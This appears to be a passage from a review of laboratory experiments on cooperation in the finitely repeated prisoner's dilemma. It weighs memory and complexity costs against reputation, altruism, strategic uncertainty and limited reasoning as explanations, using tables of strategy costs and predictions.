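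Beginners cooperate in the last round more often than experienced players do. A defender of the memory charge could argue that this is because counting becomes easier with practice, but beginners' last-round cooperation was often part of a confused game. In the experiments that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, between 14% and 37% of people cooperated in the last round of their first game when it had eight or ten rounds. Only 36% to 61% cooperated in round 1 of those games, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have cooperated from the start. Most players also switched between the two moves in ways that no threshold strategy would.

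One weakness of the tit-for-tat equilibrium is that players may drift towards always cooperating, but this matters less in practice than in theory. Embrey and colleagues found no sign of anyone cooperating unconditionally, and even their most cooperative participant defected at least 15 times in the last ten games. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's five treatments, 8 of the 246 people chose to always cooperate.

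However, reading the other player's last move may take a little effort. Romero and Rosokha made participants press the key for that move before they could go on, because someone who has settled into cooperating might otherwise click through the next round without noticing a defection.

### A visible round counter

Halpern and Pass suggest testing their assumption by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If people then play differently, this could be a sign that remembering the round number takes mental effort. They mention that competitive swimmers use counters to keep track of how many laps are left.

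The memory-charge model predicts that players in this experiment who have a counter on the screen will defect in every round. The counter lets a player stop cooperating at any chosen round without remembering anything, so the usual proof against cooperation applies again.

The experiments described above came close to providing a round counter. The instructions in Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) state twice that each game will last eight rounds. They don't mention a counter, but after every round players could look up all the earlier ones, so after seven rounds they could tell that the next was the last. Selten and Stoecker's students kept a written record of their decisions and earnings. Mao and colleagues showed players the other player's move and their own running totals, but it is unclear whether they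 also showed the round number.

Players who could look up the round number still cooperated for most of the game. In the easy eight-round game, they cooperated in 88% of first rounds in the second half of the experiment. Nearly all of Selten and Stoecker's experienced pairs cooperated for at least four rounds. The effort of remembering the round number can't explain this, because the players didn't have to remember it. They evidently checked the record, since they planned their defections for particular rounds near the end, so avoiding the small effort of checking doesn't seem to explain their cooperation either.

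A proper test would compare the same game with and without a round counter. In the version without it, the experimenter would also have to hide the history and any running totals, and stop people from taking notes. The game should be long enough for people to lose count, which few would do in eight rounds. If cooperation lasted to the end more often without the counter than with it, limited memory would be a plausible reason.

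If a round counter reduced cooperation, the effort it saves people in keeping count would not be the only possible explanation, because a countdown also draws attention to the end of the game and may prompt people to think about defecting. A third group could be reminded throughout of the total number of rounds but not shown the current round number. If this reminder reduced cooperation as much as the counter did, the effect would come from attention to the end and not from the effort of keeping count.

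## Evidence that people avoid complex strategies

An experiment that hides the round number would show whether limited memory keeps people cooperating to the end. Other experiments have already measured how much people dislike following complicated rules and what they do when a rule becomes easier or harder to follow. The computational explanation works only if people dislike complexity, dislike counting rounds more than playing tit-for-tat, and dislike it enough to outweigh what they would gain by defecting in the last round.

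### What people give up to avoid a rule

*What Makes a Rule Complex?* (Oprea 2020) directly measured the cost of carrying out automata. Its 275 subjects, mostly undergraduates in California, each followed 14 rules, such as "choose X until you see B, then switch to Y forever". For each rule, a computer showed 20 random letters one at a time, and the subject typed the 20 answers that the rule required. There was no opponent, and the letters had no meaning.

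Oprea then asked subjects for the lowest payment, between $2 and $6, at which they would follow each rule instead of an easy one that paid $2 and only required typing the same letter every time. The computer drew a payment at random, and the harder rule applied only if the draw was at least the amount named. Because the draw set the payment, nobody gained by exaggerating. Subjects had to follow the selected rule ten more times, so the amount they named above $2 is the cost of following the harder rule for 200 moves.

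Several of the rules are strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the two letters standing for the other player's cooperation and defection.

| Rule, as a strategy | States | Average cost | Average cost for subjects with at most one mistake | Seconds per run | Runs with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | $0.69 | $0.48 | 15 | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | $1.00 | $0.71 | 57 | 8% |
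| Defect after three defections, start again after one cooperation | 4 | $1.23 | $0.87 | 49 | 7% |
| A four-state rule with no shortcut | 4 | $1.73 | $1.28 | 74 | 16% |
| Tit-for-tat written out twice | 4 | $1.79 | $1.33 | 73 | 9% |

An extra state added about 24 cents to the cost of following a rule, or a fifth of the average cost. An extra transition, which makes a state react to what has just happened, added about 12 cents. Rules that end in a state they never leave, like grim trigger, cost less, by about as much as an extra state adds. The costs varied a lot between people. Just under 10% would give up nothing to avoid any of the rules, while the median subject wanted 20 cents to follow the least unpleasant rule and $2.35 to follow the most unpleasant one.

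Subjects seem to have avoided complex rules because they disliked the work. Fear of losing money through mistakes explains little of the avoidance, since the median subject made one mistake in 14 runs and careful subjects ranked the rules in nearly the same order as everyone else.

Practice made the work less unpleasant. After ten more runs with one of the two hardest rules, subjects who had made few mistakes wanted 48 cents less to continue with it, about the value of two states. But when Oprea changed only the letters in the rule, about half of that reduction disappeared, and subjects were nearly as slow as at the start. So people who have become good at one strategy may still find a slightly different one tiresome.

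### Whether tit-for-tat is free

The memory-charge model requires that tit-for-tat cost no more than always cooperating. Oprea's subjects wanted an extra $1.00 to follow tit-for-tat for 200 moves, or half a cent per move. A fifth of them had to work out the final answer in their heads without typing the others, which raised the amount they wanted by about 30 cents, so the average for ordinary play would be closer to 94 cents. The subjects found it a nuisance to react to the latest letter even though it was on the screen, so the condition did not hold, at least for them.

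Grim trigger was easier to carry out than tit-for-tat, although the model counts only grim trigger as needing memory. This is largely because the letters were random. The letter that sets off grim trigger appeared after two letters on average, and from then on the subject only had to press the same key. When two players cooperate, neither sets off grim trigger, and under either strategy they have to watch for a defection in every round, so the difference in difficulty would probably be smaller in an actual game. Grim trigger also needs no memory if the screen shows both players' last moves, since it cooperates only when both have just cooperated. That makes it less surprising that about as many people chose grim trigger as tit-for-tat when Dal Bó and Fréchette asked them for a plan.

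Oprea also varied how much subjects had to remember. One group could see all the earlier letters and answers, and another could see only the latest of each. The average cost differed by 2 cents between the groups, with a standard error of 11 cents. An effect of 20 cents could have gone undetected, but there is no sign that people mainly object to remembering past events.

A measure that counts every state fits these results better, though it ignores the difficulty of reacting. Of the theoretical measures, Banks and Sundaram's fits best because it considers both states and transitions. This counts against computational cost as an explanation for cooperation, since constant defection is the only equilibrium that remains under their measure.

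However, the theory reaches that result by assuming that players remove every unnecessary part of their strategies, and Oprea's subjects were poor at this. The last rule in the table always produces the same answers as tit-for-tat, because its second half repeats its first. Subjects still wanted 79 cents more to follow it than to follow tit-for-tat, and slightly more than to follow a rule that really needs four states. People who don't notice that an instruction is repeated might also not notice that they never use a punishment, and a cooperative pair could then last longer than the model allows. The comparison isn't exact, because these subjects didn't devise their own rules. Players who do may more easily see which parts they don't use.

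### What it costs to count to the last round

Counting is the most important cost for cooperation in a finite game. The third rule in the table, tit-for-tat with a count to three added, cost 23 cents more than tit-for-tat. It cost 50 cents less than the four-state rule below it, even though the two have the same number of states and transitions as automata. Removing two states would save almost exactly the same amount. People apparently kept a running count in their heads, which was much easier than moving between states with different instructions.

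In the models of Neyman and Rubinstein, counting to N takes N separate states. The next table compares the cost of a counter calculated that way with its cost calculated from the counting rule. Both methods spread Oprea's costs evenly over the moves, and the last column shows the cost of the states needed beyond tit-for-tat's two.

| Experiment | Gain from defecting in the last round | Cost of a counter, from the counting rule | Cost of a counter, at one state per round |
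|---|---|---|---|
| Embrey and colleagues, easy, 8 rounds | 4 to 5 cents | about 1 cent | about 6 cents |
| Embrey and colleagues, difficult, 8 rounds | 11 to 16 cents | about 1 cent | about 6 cents |
| Mao and colleagues, 10 rounds | about 1 cent | about 1 cent | about 10 cents |

About 60% of the players in Mao and colleagues' experiment learned to defect near the end. If every round took another state, hardly any of them would have done so, because they would have spent 10 cents' worth of effort to gain a cent. The costs based on the counting rule are more plausible, and they are well below the gain in both of Embrey and colleagues' games, where experienced players almost always defected in the last round.

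These conversions are rough. Counting to eight may be harder than counting to three, and people paid for online tasks may value effort differently from students in California. Oprea also raises the possibility that part of the cost comes from taking in a rule at the start. But even if counting in a single eight-round game cost as much as counting in a whole 20-move run, 2.3 cents, it would not outweigh the gain. Players in these experiments could also often look up the round number, which makes the true cost even smaller.

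### Simpler rules when people can choose

People who dislike a rule may not be willing to give up money to avoid it in a game. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested this with a task in which people devised their own rules. They repeatedly chose between two options. The option they tried first always paid 0.65. The other paid a fixed amount that was equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1, and they could find out which only by trying it.

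The second option pays 0.55 on average, 0.10 less than the first, but trying it once gives a one in three chance of discovering that it pays 0.35 more for the rest of the game. The trial is worthwhile if the game continues after each round with a probability of at least 0.46, as it did in the experiment. The best plan is therefore to try the second option immediately and go back if it pays nothing. In its general form, this plan takes four states. Someone who always starts with the same option needs only three, and someone who never tries the other option needs one.

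In the main version of the experiment, subjects had to remember their past choices and payments. The experimenters scrambled the keys and the screen layout so that neither could serve as a reminder. Fewer than half the subjects behaved optimally in a typical game, but up to 90% did when the computer kept track of past choices and payments. Even the subjects who behaved optimally without this help nearly always began each game with the same option, which let them use a strategy with one fewer state without losing any money.

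Two further versions of the experiment make it unlikely that the first group was just confused. In one, subjects did a second task at the same time. They took twice as long to decide, but the second task had no systematic effect on the rules they used. In the other, subjects who started with the computer's help and then lost it were five times as likely to switch to a simpler rule as those who kept it.

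This is the best evidence that the effort of keeping track changes what people do. But it comes from a single-person task, with no opponent's strategy to guess, and the screen was designed to make remembering hard. Players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma experiment get much more help remembering.

Giving people something else to remember also changes how they play against each other. In 1998, the biologists Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either continuously or with a turn at the card-matching game Memory after each round. The interrupted players relied less on strategies like win-stay, lose-shift and more on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat. We would expect this shift if people try to use less memory, because win-stay, lose-shift requires more of it than forgiving tit-for-tat.

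*Three faces of complexity in strategic choice*, by Guan and Oprea, studies how people choose strategies in the indefinitely repeated game. According to *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026), it found that people often gave up as much as 44% of their potential earnings to avoid rules that were hard to carry out, and that this aversion varied little with cognitive ability. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 version for a second finding, that simplicity can make a strategy focal, meaning that players expect each other to choose it because it stands out. Simplicity could then help explain how two players come to expect the same equilibrium, which the cost models leave open. Tit-for-tat is a more obvious choice than a strategy with a hundred states, but if only simplicity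 mattered, always defecting would stand out even more.

People in the laboratory mostly use strategies that are simple by Oprea's estimates. The five simplest are always cooperating, always defecting, grim trigger, tit-for-tat, and a tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. They account for over three quarters of strategies in most studies of the repeated game. More complex strategies become common when the computer sometimes changes a player's move at random. A majority of players then use something more complex than tit-for-tat, for instance by waiting for a second or third defection before they punish. The extra effort is worthwhile because the simple strategies would respond to every accident with prolonged retaliation. Oprea made this comparison after the fact, and it leaves out what players believed about each other. No measure of complexity can explain why always cooperating is much rarer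 than always defecting, since the two are equally simple.

### Costs that work against cooperation

The effort of counting rounds helps sustain cooperation in a finite game, but the effort of reacting to the other player undermines it. Always defecting requires neither counting nor reacting. A player who finds tit-for-tat tiresome can switch to always defecting as easily as to always cooperating, and defecting is safer.

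Oprea's estimate gives an idea of the size of this effect. In the easy eight-round game of Embrey and colleagues, tit-for-tat earns 17 points less than always defecting against a defector, and 72 points more against another tit-for-tat player. Without costs, it is the better choice if the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player exceeds 17/(17 + 72), or 19%. At half a cent per move, following tit-for-tat for eight rounds costs 4 cents, which is worth 10 to 12 points in that game. The chance now has to exceed

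(17 + 10)/89 ≈ 30% to (17 + 12)/89 ≈ 33%.

Cooperation remains attractive to an optimist, but a player who puts the chance at 25% would now rather defect.

Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, made cooperation harder to carry out in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the cooperative move depended on the current state of the game, so a cooperator had to keep track of the state while a constant defector could ignore it. Fewer players then adopted cooperative strategies, and more adopted simple selfish ones. In another version, the defecting move depended on the state instead. Cooperation still fell, even though unconditional cooperation was no harder than before and defection was harder. This makes sense if people cooperate only when they can also punish, since punishing had become harder too. Jones also found that people with higher scores on standardised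 tests were more likely to cooperate.

Banovetz and Oprea regard this as indirect evidence, because a game with changing states differs from the ordinary one in other ways besides the number of states a strategy needs. An extra state in the game doesn't always deter people, either. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* reports that players in experiments readily made their cooperation conditional in a two-state extension of the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. People may accept some complexity if they can see its purpose.

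A cost of changing strategy can also hold cooperation back. Halpern and Pass defended their model partly by arguing that people stick with a strategy because switching is a bother. The experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation: The Role of Costly Strategy Adjustments* compared games in which players could change strategies for free with games in which they had to pay. Both groups started with strategies that favoured defection, and only the group with free changes learned to cooperate more, so the cost of switching preserved the habit of defecting.

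### Ability, consistency and mistakes

If following a strategy is hard, people who find it easier should play differently. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave players an intelligence test and matched those with similar scores in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Only the groups with higher scores settled into cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) traced the difference to mistakes in carrying out strategies.

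They distinguished two kinds of mistake, which correspond to two parts of an automaton. An action error is choosing the wrong action for the current state, such as defecting by accident while intending to cooperate. A transition error is switching to the wrong state, such as failing to notice that the other player has defected and should now be punished. Intelligence was mainly related to transition errors.

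Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues repeated the experiment but grouped people by consistency. Their 256 participants first made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. The prices of points varied, so the choices could contradict each other, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how far they were from the choices of someone with stable preferences. Participants then played 30 repeated games with others in the same quarter of the score ranking. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75.

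The most consistent quarter of participants cooperated no more than the others in the first round. By the later games, they cooperated nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for the others. The table gives the estimated errors and strategies for the first and second halves of the session.

| | Top quarter, first → second half (%) | Other three quarters, first → second half (%) |
|---|---|---|
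| Action errors | 8.5 → 2.4 | 12.5 → 8.5 |
| Transition errors | 2.6 → 1.8 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Always defect | 22 → 15 | 39 → 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 31 → 36 | 26 → 26 |
| Grim trigger | 33 → 43 | 25 → 27 |

Even a small rate of action errors greatly disrupts cooperation. Suppose two players both mean to cooperate for four rounds, the expected length of a game, and each move independently goes wrong at the second-half error rate. They have an 82% chance of avoiding an accidental defection in the top quarter, but only a 49% chance in the other three quarters. A strategy that punishes defections is much less rewarding at the higher error rate, so people who make many mistakes, or who play with others who do, have a reason to keep defecting.

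Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that consistency reduces action errors while intelligence reduces transition errors. By the second half, however, the most consistent quarter of participants also made half as many transition errors as the others, so the two effects are less separate than this conclusion suggests. The study also did not assign consistency at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways that matter.

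More important for the explanation of cooperation, all of these games had an unknown end. The studies of ability show that people who can reliably carry out a conditional strategy are better at cooperating when cooperation is already an equilibrium. In a game with a known end, a memory charge should reverse this pattern, since the players who keep count most easily would be the first to defect in the last round, but these studies do not test that prediction.

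In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), subjects played against a computer and were told that it was using grim trigger, so they had nobody to be kind to and no strategy to guess. The best reply was also as simple as a strategy can be: either cooperate in every round or defect in every round, depending on how likely the game was to continue. Only 1% to 3% of subjects followed the theory's prediction exactly in all their games, and only 3% to 8% followed it at least 95% of the time.

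An earlier version of *Facing the Grim Truth* reports that some of the others cooperated for a while and then defected, perhaps hoping to catch the last round before the game stopped. Some went back to cooperating after they had defected, which gains nothing against an opponent that never cooperates again after a defection. People with lower cognitive scores made more of these errors. A dislike of complexity cannot explain the errors, because the one-state strategy would have taken less effort and earned the most.

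## Other explanations of the same cooperation

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues explained cooperation in a game with a known end in 1982, before Neyman and Rubinstein did, and without limiting anybody's memory. Other economists have offered explanations that don't involve the effort of following a strategy. All these explanations have to account for the same facts: people cooperate for a long time, stop shortly before the end, and stop earlier with practice.

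### Passing for a tit-for-tat player

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, a player may be unsure of the other's options, motives or behaviour. In the best-known version, there is a small chance that the opponent always plays tit-for-tat. A selfish opponent then has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player for most of the game, because an unprovoked defection would reveal that they are not one.

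In this example, the game has ten rounds, no discounting and the standard payoffs, where a player who cooperates in a round loses 2 points and gives the other player 8. Row is selfish. Column is a tit-for-tat player with probability p and is otherwise selfish.

- **Round 10.** Row defects, and so does a selfish Column.
- **Round 9.** A selfish Column defects, since Row will defect in round 10 anyway. Row loses 2 by cooperating but gets 8 more in round 10 if Column plays tit-for-tat. Row therefore cooperates if 8p is at least 2, which means that p is at least 1/4.
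- **Rounds 1 to 8.** A selfish Column who defects gains 2 and loses Row's cooperation in the next round, worth 8. Column cooperates. So does Row, who would lose at least as much as a defection gains.

With p at 1/4 or more, two selfish players thus cooperate for eight rounds, although both know when the game ends.

A smaller chance that Column is a tit-for-tat player can also sustain cooperation, but Column's pretence is then less convincing, and a selfish Column has to start defecting at random before round 9. If p is 10%, both players cooperate for certain in the first six rounds. In round 7, a selfish Column cooperates with probability 1/3. If Row sees cooperation in that round, the chance that Column is a tit-for-tat player rises from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 25%, which is just enough to keep Row willing to cooperate. Working backwards in this way gives an equilibrium with the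 following stretches of certain cooperation.

| Chance that Column plays tit-for-tat | In 10 rounds | In 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 8 | 98 |
| 6.25% to 25% | 6 | 96 |
| 1.6% to 6.25% | 4 | 94 |
| 0.4% to 1.6% | 2 | 92 |

Each time the chance falls to a quarter of what it was, defection can start two rounds earlier. The number of final rounds at risk does not depend on the length of the game.

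This is close to what people do, and it assumes selfish players who can count the rounds. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman explains how tit-for-tat players could evolve in a population that also contains rational players. In Mao and colleagues' month-long experiment, about 40% of the players behaved similarly, cooperating for as long as their partner did. A player who cooperated in that experiment lost 2 points and gave the other player 4, so the cut-offs in the table become 50%, 25% and so on. A 40% share of tit-for-tat players then gives six rounds of certain cooperation, with possible defection from round 7. The other players did move their first defection earlier, to rounds 9, 8 and 7. The match may be partly luck, because only one of the two players in the example can be a tit-for-tat type, whereas either player in the experiment could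 be a steady cooperator.

A slight doubt about the length of the game can make cooperation possible, as a doubt about the opponent can. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that this can happen when the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Doubt about the length seems a weak explanation for cooperation in laboratory games, where the instructions usually announce the length to everyone.

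### Strategies that are nearly the best

Players may cooperate because they don't pursue small gains. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than some amount ε by changing strategy. Roy Radner applied this idea to oligopolies with long but finite lives. *Finite rationalizability and cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1987) cites his paper alongside the work of Neyman and Rubinstein.

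The best reply to tit-for-tat earns 2 points more over the whole game than playing tit-for-tat does. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in ε-equilibrium if ε is at least 2. In a game of 100 rounds, the gain averages 0.02 points per round. A player who ignores gains of 0.05 points per round or less would stay with tit-for-tat in any game of 40 rounds or more.

Halpern and Pass show how to turn this into a machine game. If a player loses slightly more than ε for switching to any other machine, the ε-equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. They find this most convincing when the recommended strategy takes no work to implement, for instance because somebody has put it on a web page, but any other strategy does.

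The arithmetic is the same as for the memory charge, but the switching cost deters more deviations because it applies to every change of strategy, including changes that save memory. Two grim triggers remain an equilibrium, and a tit-for-tat player has no reason to drift towards always cooperating, which was a weak point of the memory-charge equilibrium. But the switching cost also stabilizes almost everything else. Suppose both players plan to cooperate until round 6, or until round 3, then defect, and to defect earlier if the other does. Stopping one round sooner gains only 2 points in either case, so with ε = 2 any stopping round can be an equilibrium, and the account doesn't predict when defection should start.

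People do settle for strategies that are nearly the best. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, asked 394 students which strategies they expected others to use in an indefinitely repeated game. In the first game, about half of the students chose a strategy with at least 95% of the highest available payoff, given their own expectations, but only about a quarter chose the best one.

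With experience, though, players in finite games do pursue small gains. In Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game, defecting in the last round added only 3% to what a cooperator earned, yet experienced players nearly always did it. To sustain cooperation to the end, ε would have to be larger than that gain.

### Concern for the other player

Duffy and colleagues note that some people cooperate even when they play only once. Caring about the other player can explain this, but reputation and the effort of counting rounds cannot.

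Suppose a player values each point the other gets at w points of their own. Whatever the other does, defecting changes the player's satisfaction by 2 − 8w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. A player with w above 1/4 has no reason to defect in the last round, so backward induction has no last-round defection to start from.

But this kind of altruist also cooperates with someone who always defects, and hardly anyone does that. A more realistic player wants to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. For two such players, the last round has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the threat of mutual defection in that round can deter defection in earlier rounds. The best evidence for such motives comes from Mao and colleagues' exit survey, in which many players reported restraint.

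Concern for others doesn't explain everyone's behaviour, because experienced players nearly always defect in the last round. It explains the behaviour of a minority much better. If selfish players know that this minority exists, they have a reason to cooperate early, just as they do when an opponent might be a tit-for-tat player.

### Not knowing what the other player will do

A selfish player who can count the rounds still has to guess the opponent's strategy, a problem economists call strategic uncertainty. It can be measured by the belief a player needs to justify grim trigger. Embrey and colleagues calculated this belief for finite games. In an indefinitely repeated game with the standard payoffs and a continuation probability δ, the required belief is (1 − δ)/(3δ), or one in nine when δ = 0.75.

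In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested this measure by changing the number of players. Participants played an indefinitely repeated game in which cooperating cost a player a fixed sum each round. Each player earned $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75, so on average three more rounds followed.

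Suppose that cooperating costs $9. A player who tries it in round 1 gives up $9 for certain and can gain 3 × $9 = $27 later if all the others cooperate too, so the chance that they all do must be at least 1/3. With one other player, that player must cooperate with a probability of at least 1/3. With three others who decide independently, each must cooperate with a probability of about 69%, because 0.69³ ≈ 1/3. If the cost falls to $1 and the possible gain stays at $27, the required probability for a group of four falls to 33% per person.

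| Players | Cost of cooperating | Required chance per person | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

The percentages come from the last five of 20 games. The measure predicts cooperation fairly well in later rounds but less well in the first. When the required chance was 33%, first-round cooperation was 50% in one game and 79% in another.

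Complexity can't explain the drop in cooperation from 50% to 3.5%. After each round, players learned only whether all the others had cooperated, so grim trigger needed the same two states in a group of four as in a pair. Letting the four players chat before the game raised their first-round cooperation to 95%. Chatting helped them learn what to expect from each other without making the strategy any easier to carry out.

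Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions. First-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% when groups of four became pairs. When pairs became groups of four, it stayed high at first and then fell to 17% over ten games. Players seem to carry expectations into a new game and correct them slowly.

All of these games had an unknown end. In a finite game, the same kind of learning would produce the small adjustments that Selten and Stoecker described. Learning can explain cooperation even when cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Nachbar's simulations showed this, because cooperation in them lasted a long time but eventually ended.

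### Reasoning only a few steps ahead

Backward induction from round 100 takes a hundred steps, and perhaps people stop after two or three. In level-k models, a level-1 player makes a best reply to an unsophisticated "level-0" player, a level-2 player makes a best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

If level 0 means playing tit-for-tat to the end, level 1 defects in the last round, level 2 in the last two and level 3 in the last three. By the end of Selten and Stoecker's experiment, students intended on average to first defect between rounds 7 and 8 of ten, which corresponds to level 3 or 4. This explanation limits how far players reason when choosing a strategy, whereas Halpern and Pass's model doesn't count the computation used to make that choice.

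The prediction depends heavily on how level-0 players behave. Gill and Rosokha assume that they pick at random from ten strategies. They classified students as level 1 or level 2 using both their strategies and their stated expectations, because either alone can mislead. For example, a student who always defects may expect opponents to choose strategies at random, or may expect everyone else to defect too.

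| Fits the description of | First game (%) | Twenty-fifth game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Level 2 only | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| Both | 34.5 | 25.6 |
| Neither | 30.7 | 34.1 |

Among students who fitted only one level, the chance of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first. It was 9 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation in score on a reasoning test.

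More steps of reasoning did not always lead to more defection. Gill and Rosokha also assigned each student who fitted both levels to the closer one. Under this classification, 84% of level-2 students chose always to defect in the first game when mutual cooperation paid little. When it paid a lot, none of them chose a strategy that opens with a defection, because they were responding to the cooperative opponents they expected.

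The model doesn't explain the behavior of a third of the students, and it allows a fair amount of error in the rest. The players also didn't know when the games would end, so the results don't show how many steps people reason back from a known last round. In finite games, Embrey and colleagues found evidence that people respond mainly to what cooperation can earn, which counts against depth of reasoning as the main explanation.

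### Where the predictions part

The table compares the accounts in a finite game. The fifth column is for the case where players know they face a program that uses grim trigger. Their best response is to defect only in the last round.

| Account | First defection | With experience | In a longer game | Against a known grim-trigger program | If a round counter appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory charge, everyone on tit-for-tat | Never | No change, unless counting gets easier | Easier to sustain if later rounds count for less | Never defect | Defect from round 1 |
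| Reputation | Last few rounds | Earlier if steady cooperators prove rare | Same number of rounds at risk | Defect in last round | No change |
| Approximate equilibrium | Any round | No clear direction | Easier to sustain if players judge by the average | Any plan close to the best | No change |
| Concern for others | Never, among those who care enough | No change | No change | Defect in last round | No change |
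| Strategic uncertainty and learning | Around when opponents have stopped before | Follows what opponents do | More cooperation at the start | Defect in last round | No change |
| Limited depth of reasoning | A few rounds before the end | Earlier | Same number of rounds at risk | Defect in last round | Little change |

The round counter would separate the memory charge from everything else. Experiments have come closer to testing the fifth column.

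### Raising the chance of meeting tit-for-tat

Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) tested the reputation model directly by varying whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely an opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. According to Duffy and colleagues, subjects in part of the experiment knew the probability that they were facing a program playing tit-for-tat instead of another person. They cooperated more when that probability was higher.

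The reputation model predicts this increase in cooperation, and so does strategic uncertainty, since cooperating is safer when the opponent is likely to play tit-for-tat. People who cooperate out of kindness should instead cooperate less as the program becomes more likely, because nobody benefits when a program earns points. The result is also hard to reconcile with a memory charge that keeps everyone on tit-for-tat, because those players would already be cooperating in every round and could not respond to the program.

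Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds a role for "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that subjects bring from outside the laboratory. It also reports that subjects' beliefs about how often they would meet an altruist may have been about right. So reputations can matter even if the experimenter doesn't plant tit-for-tat players.

Embrey and colleagues' re-analysis showed that practice raised cooperation in round 1 of this experiment and eliminated it in round 10. Reputation-building should produce both a rise and a late collapse, but the complete lack of cooperation in round 10 fits the model less well. If nobody cooperates in the last round any more, experienced players have less and less reason to believe in altruists, and the model then predicts that cooperation will start to break down earlier. Still, the lack of cooperation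 in round 10 doesn't prove that tit-for-tat players had disappeared, because those who had seen a defection would also defect in that round.

### Playing against a known program

Duffy and colleagues went further and replaced the other person with a grim-trigger program. The screen showed the program's next move before subjects chose their own. Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, mutual defection 30, defecting on a cooperator 120 and cooperating with a defector 15. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ. With these payoffs, a subject should cooperate throughout if δ is above 0.5 and defect throughout if it is below.

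Hardly anyone did this consistently. The mistakes say something about nearly every rival account.

Some subjects cooperated even when the game was unlikely to continue. With δ = 0.1, first-round cooperation was 10% among the first group of students, 26% among online workers and 15% among a later group of students. Neither kindness nor reputation can explain this. Nor can approximate equilibrium, because always cooperating earns 83 points on average and always defecting earns 123, which is too large a difference for cooperation to be nearly optimal. At δ = 0.4, where over half of the first two groups cooperated in round 1, the loss is only 15 points out of 140, so approximate equilibrium is more plausible.

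Some of the cooperation attributed to kindness in experiments with human opponents may therefore be due to confusion. However, students playing the program responded more strongly to δ, raising their first-round cooperation from 10% to 76% as δ went from 0.1 to 0.7. From earlier experiments between people, Duffy and colleagues calculate a smaller rise, from 16% to 63%, even after 25 games. Removing doubt about the opponent brought behaviour closer to the theory, which suggests that such doubt matters in ordinary games.

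Duffy and colleagues use the term "end-timing" for late defections by subjects who seemed to be guessing which round would be the last. Such guesses make no sense against this program, because the chance of another round never changes. Yet between 69% and 78% of the subjects in each group switched from cooperation to lasting defection in at least one game. Some of these switches were probably slips. Between the first and second halves of the original sessions, the share of games with such a switch rose from 10% to 14% among students and from 8% to 12% among online workers.

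One student played a game with δ = 0.85, cooperating for five rounds and defecting from the sixth. The game lasted fifteen rounds. The student earned 765 points and would have earned 1,125 by cooperating throughout.

End-timing counts against the memory charge. Subjects who did it kept some track of how long a game had lasted and acted on it, even though a strategy with no memory would have done better. Subjects with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking were, if anything, more inclined to do it. End-timing also makes other researchers' estimates of error rates harder to interpret. Proto and colleagues treat a defection right after mutual cooperation as a mistake in carrying out a strategy, but it may be a deliberate guess about the last round.

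Duffy and colleagues' own explanation is inattention. People have only a rough sense of what cooperation is worth in a given game, and the rougher it is, the more they rely on habits from outside the game. Consistent with this, subjects who described themselves as patient cooperated more, but only among those with lower test scores. Inattention is a kind of computational limit, though it concerns working out what to do rather than the effort of doing it.

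The experiment does not show how people play against a known program when they also know which round is the last. Testing this would be useful because neither kindness nor uncertainty about the opponent could explain why a player cooperated to the end. If this cooperation disappeared once a round counter was on the screen, a cost of counting would be the natural explanation.

### Explanations that can hold together

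The reputation model requires only a few tit-for-tat players, whatever their reasons for playing that way. They may care about their partners or find it too much trouble to count rounds. If one person in ten has a high enough memory charge to stay with tit-for-tat, selfish players who count easily can cooperate for the first six rounds of the ten-round example. A memory charge that only some people have could then sustain cooperation among the rest. The players' own reports in Mao and colleagues' experiment suggest restraint more than forgetfulness, but restrained and forgetful players would have the same effect on everyone else.

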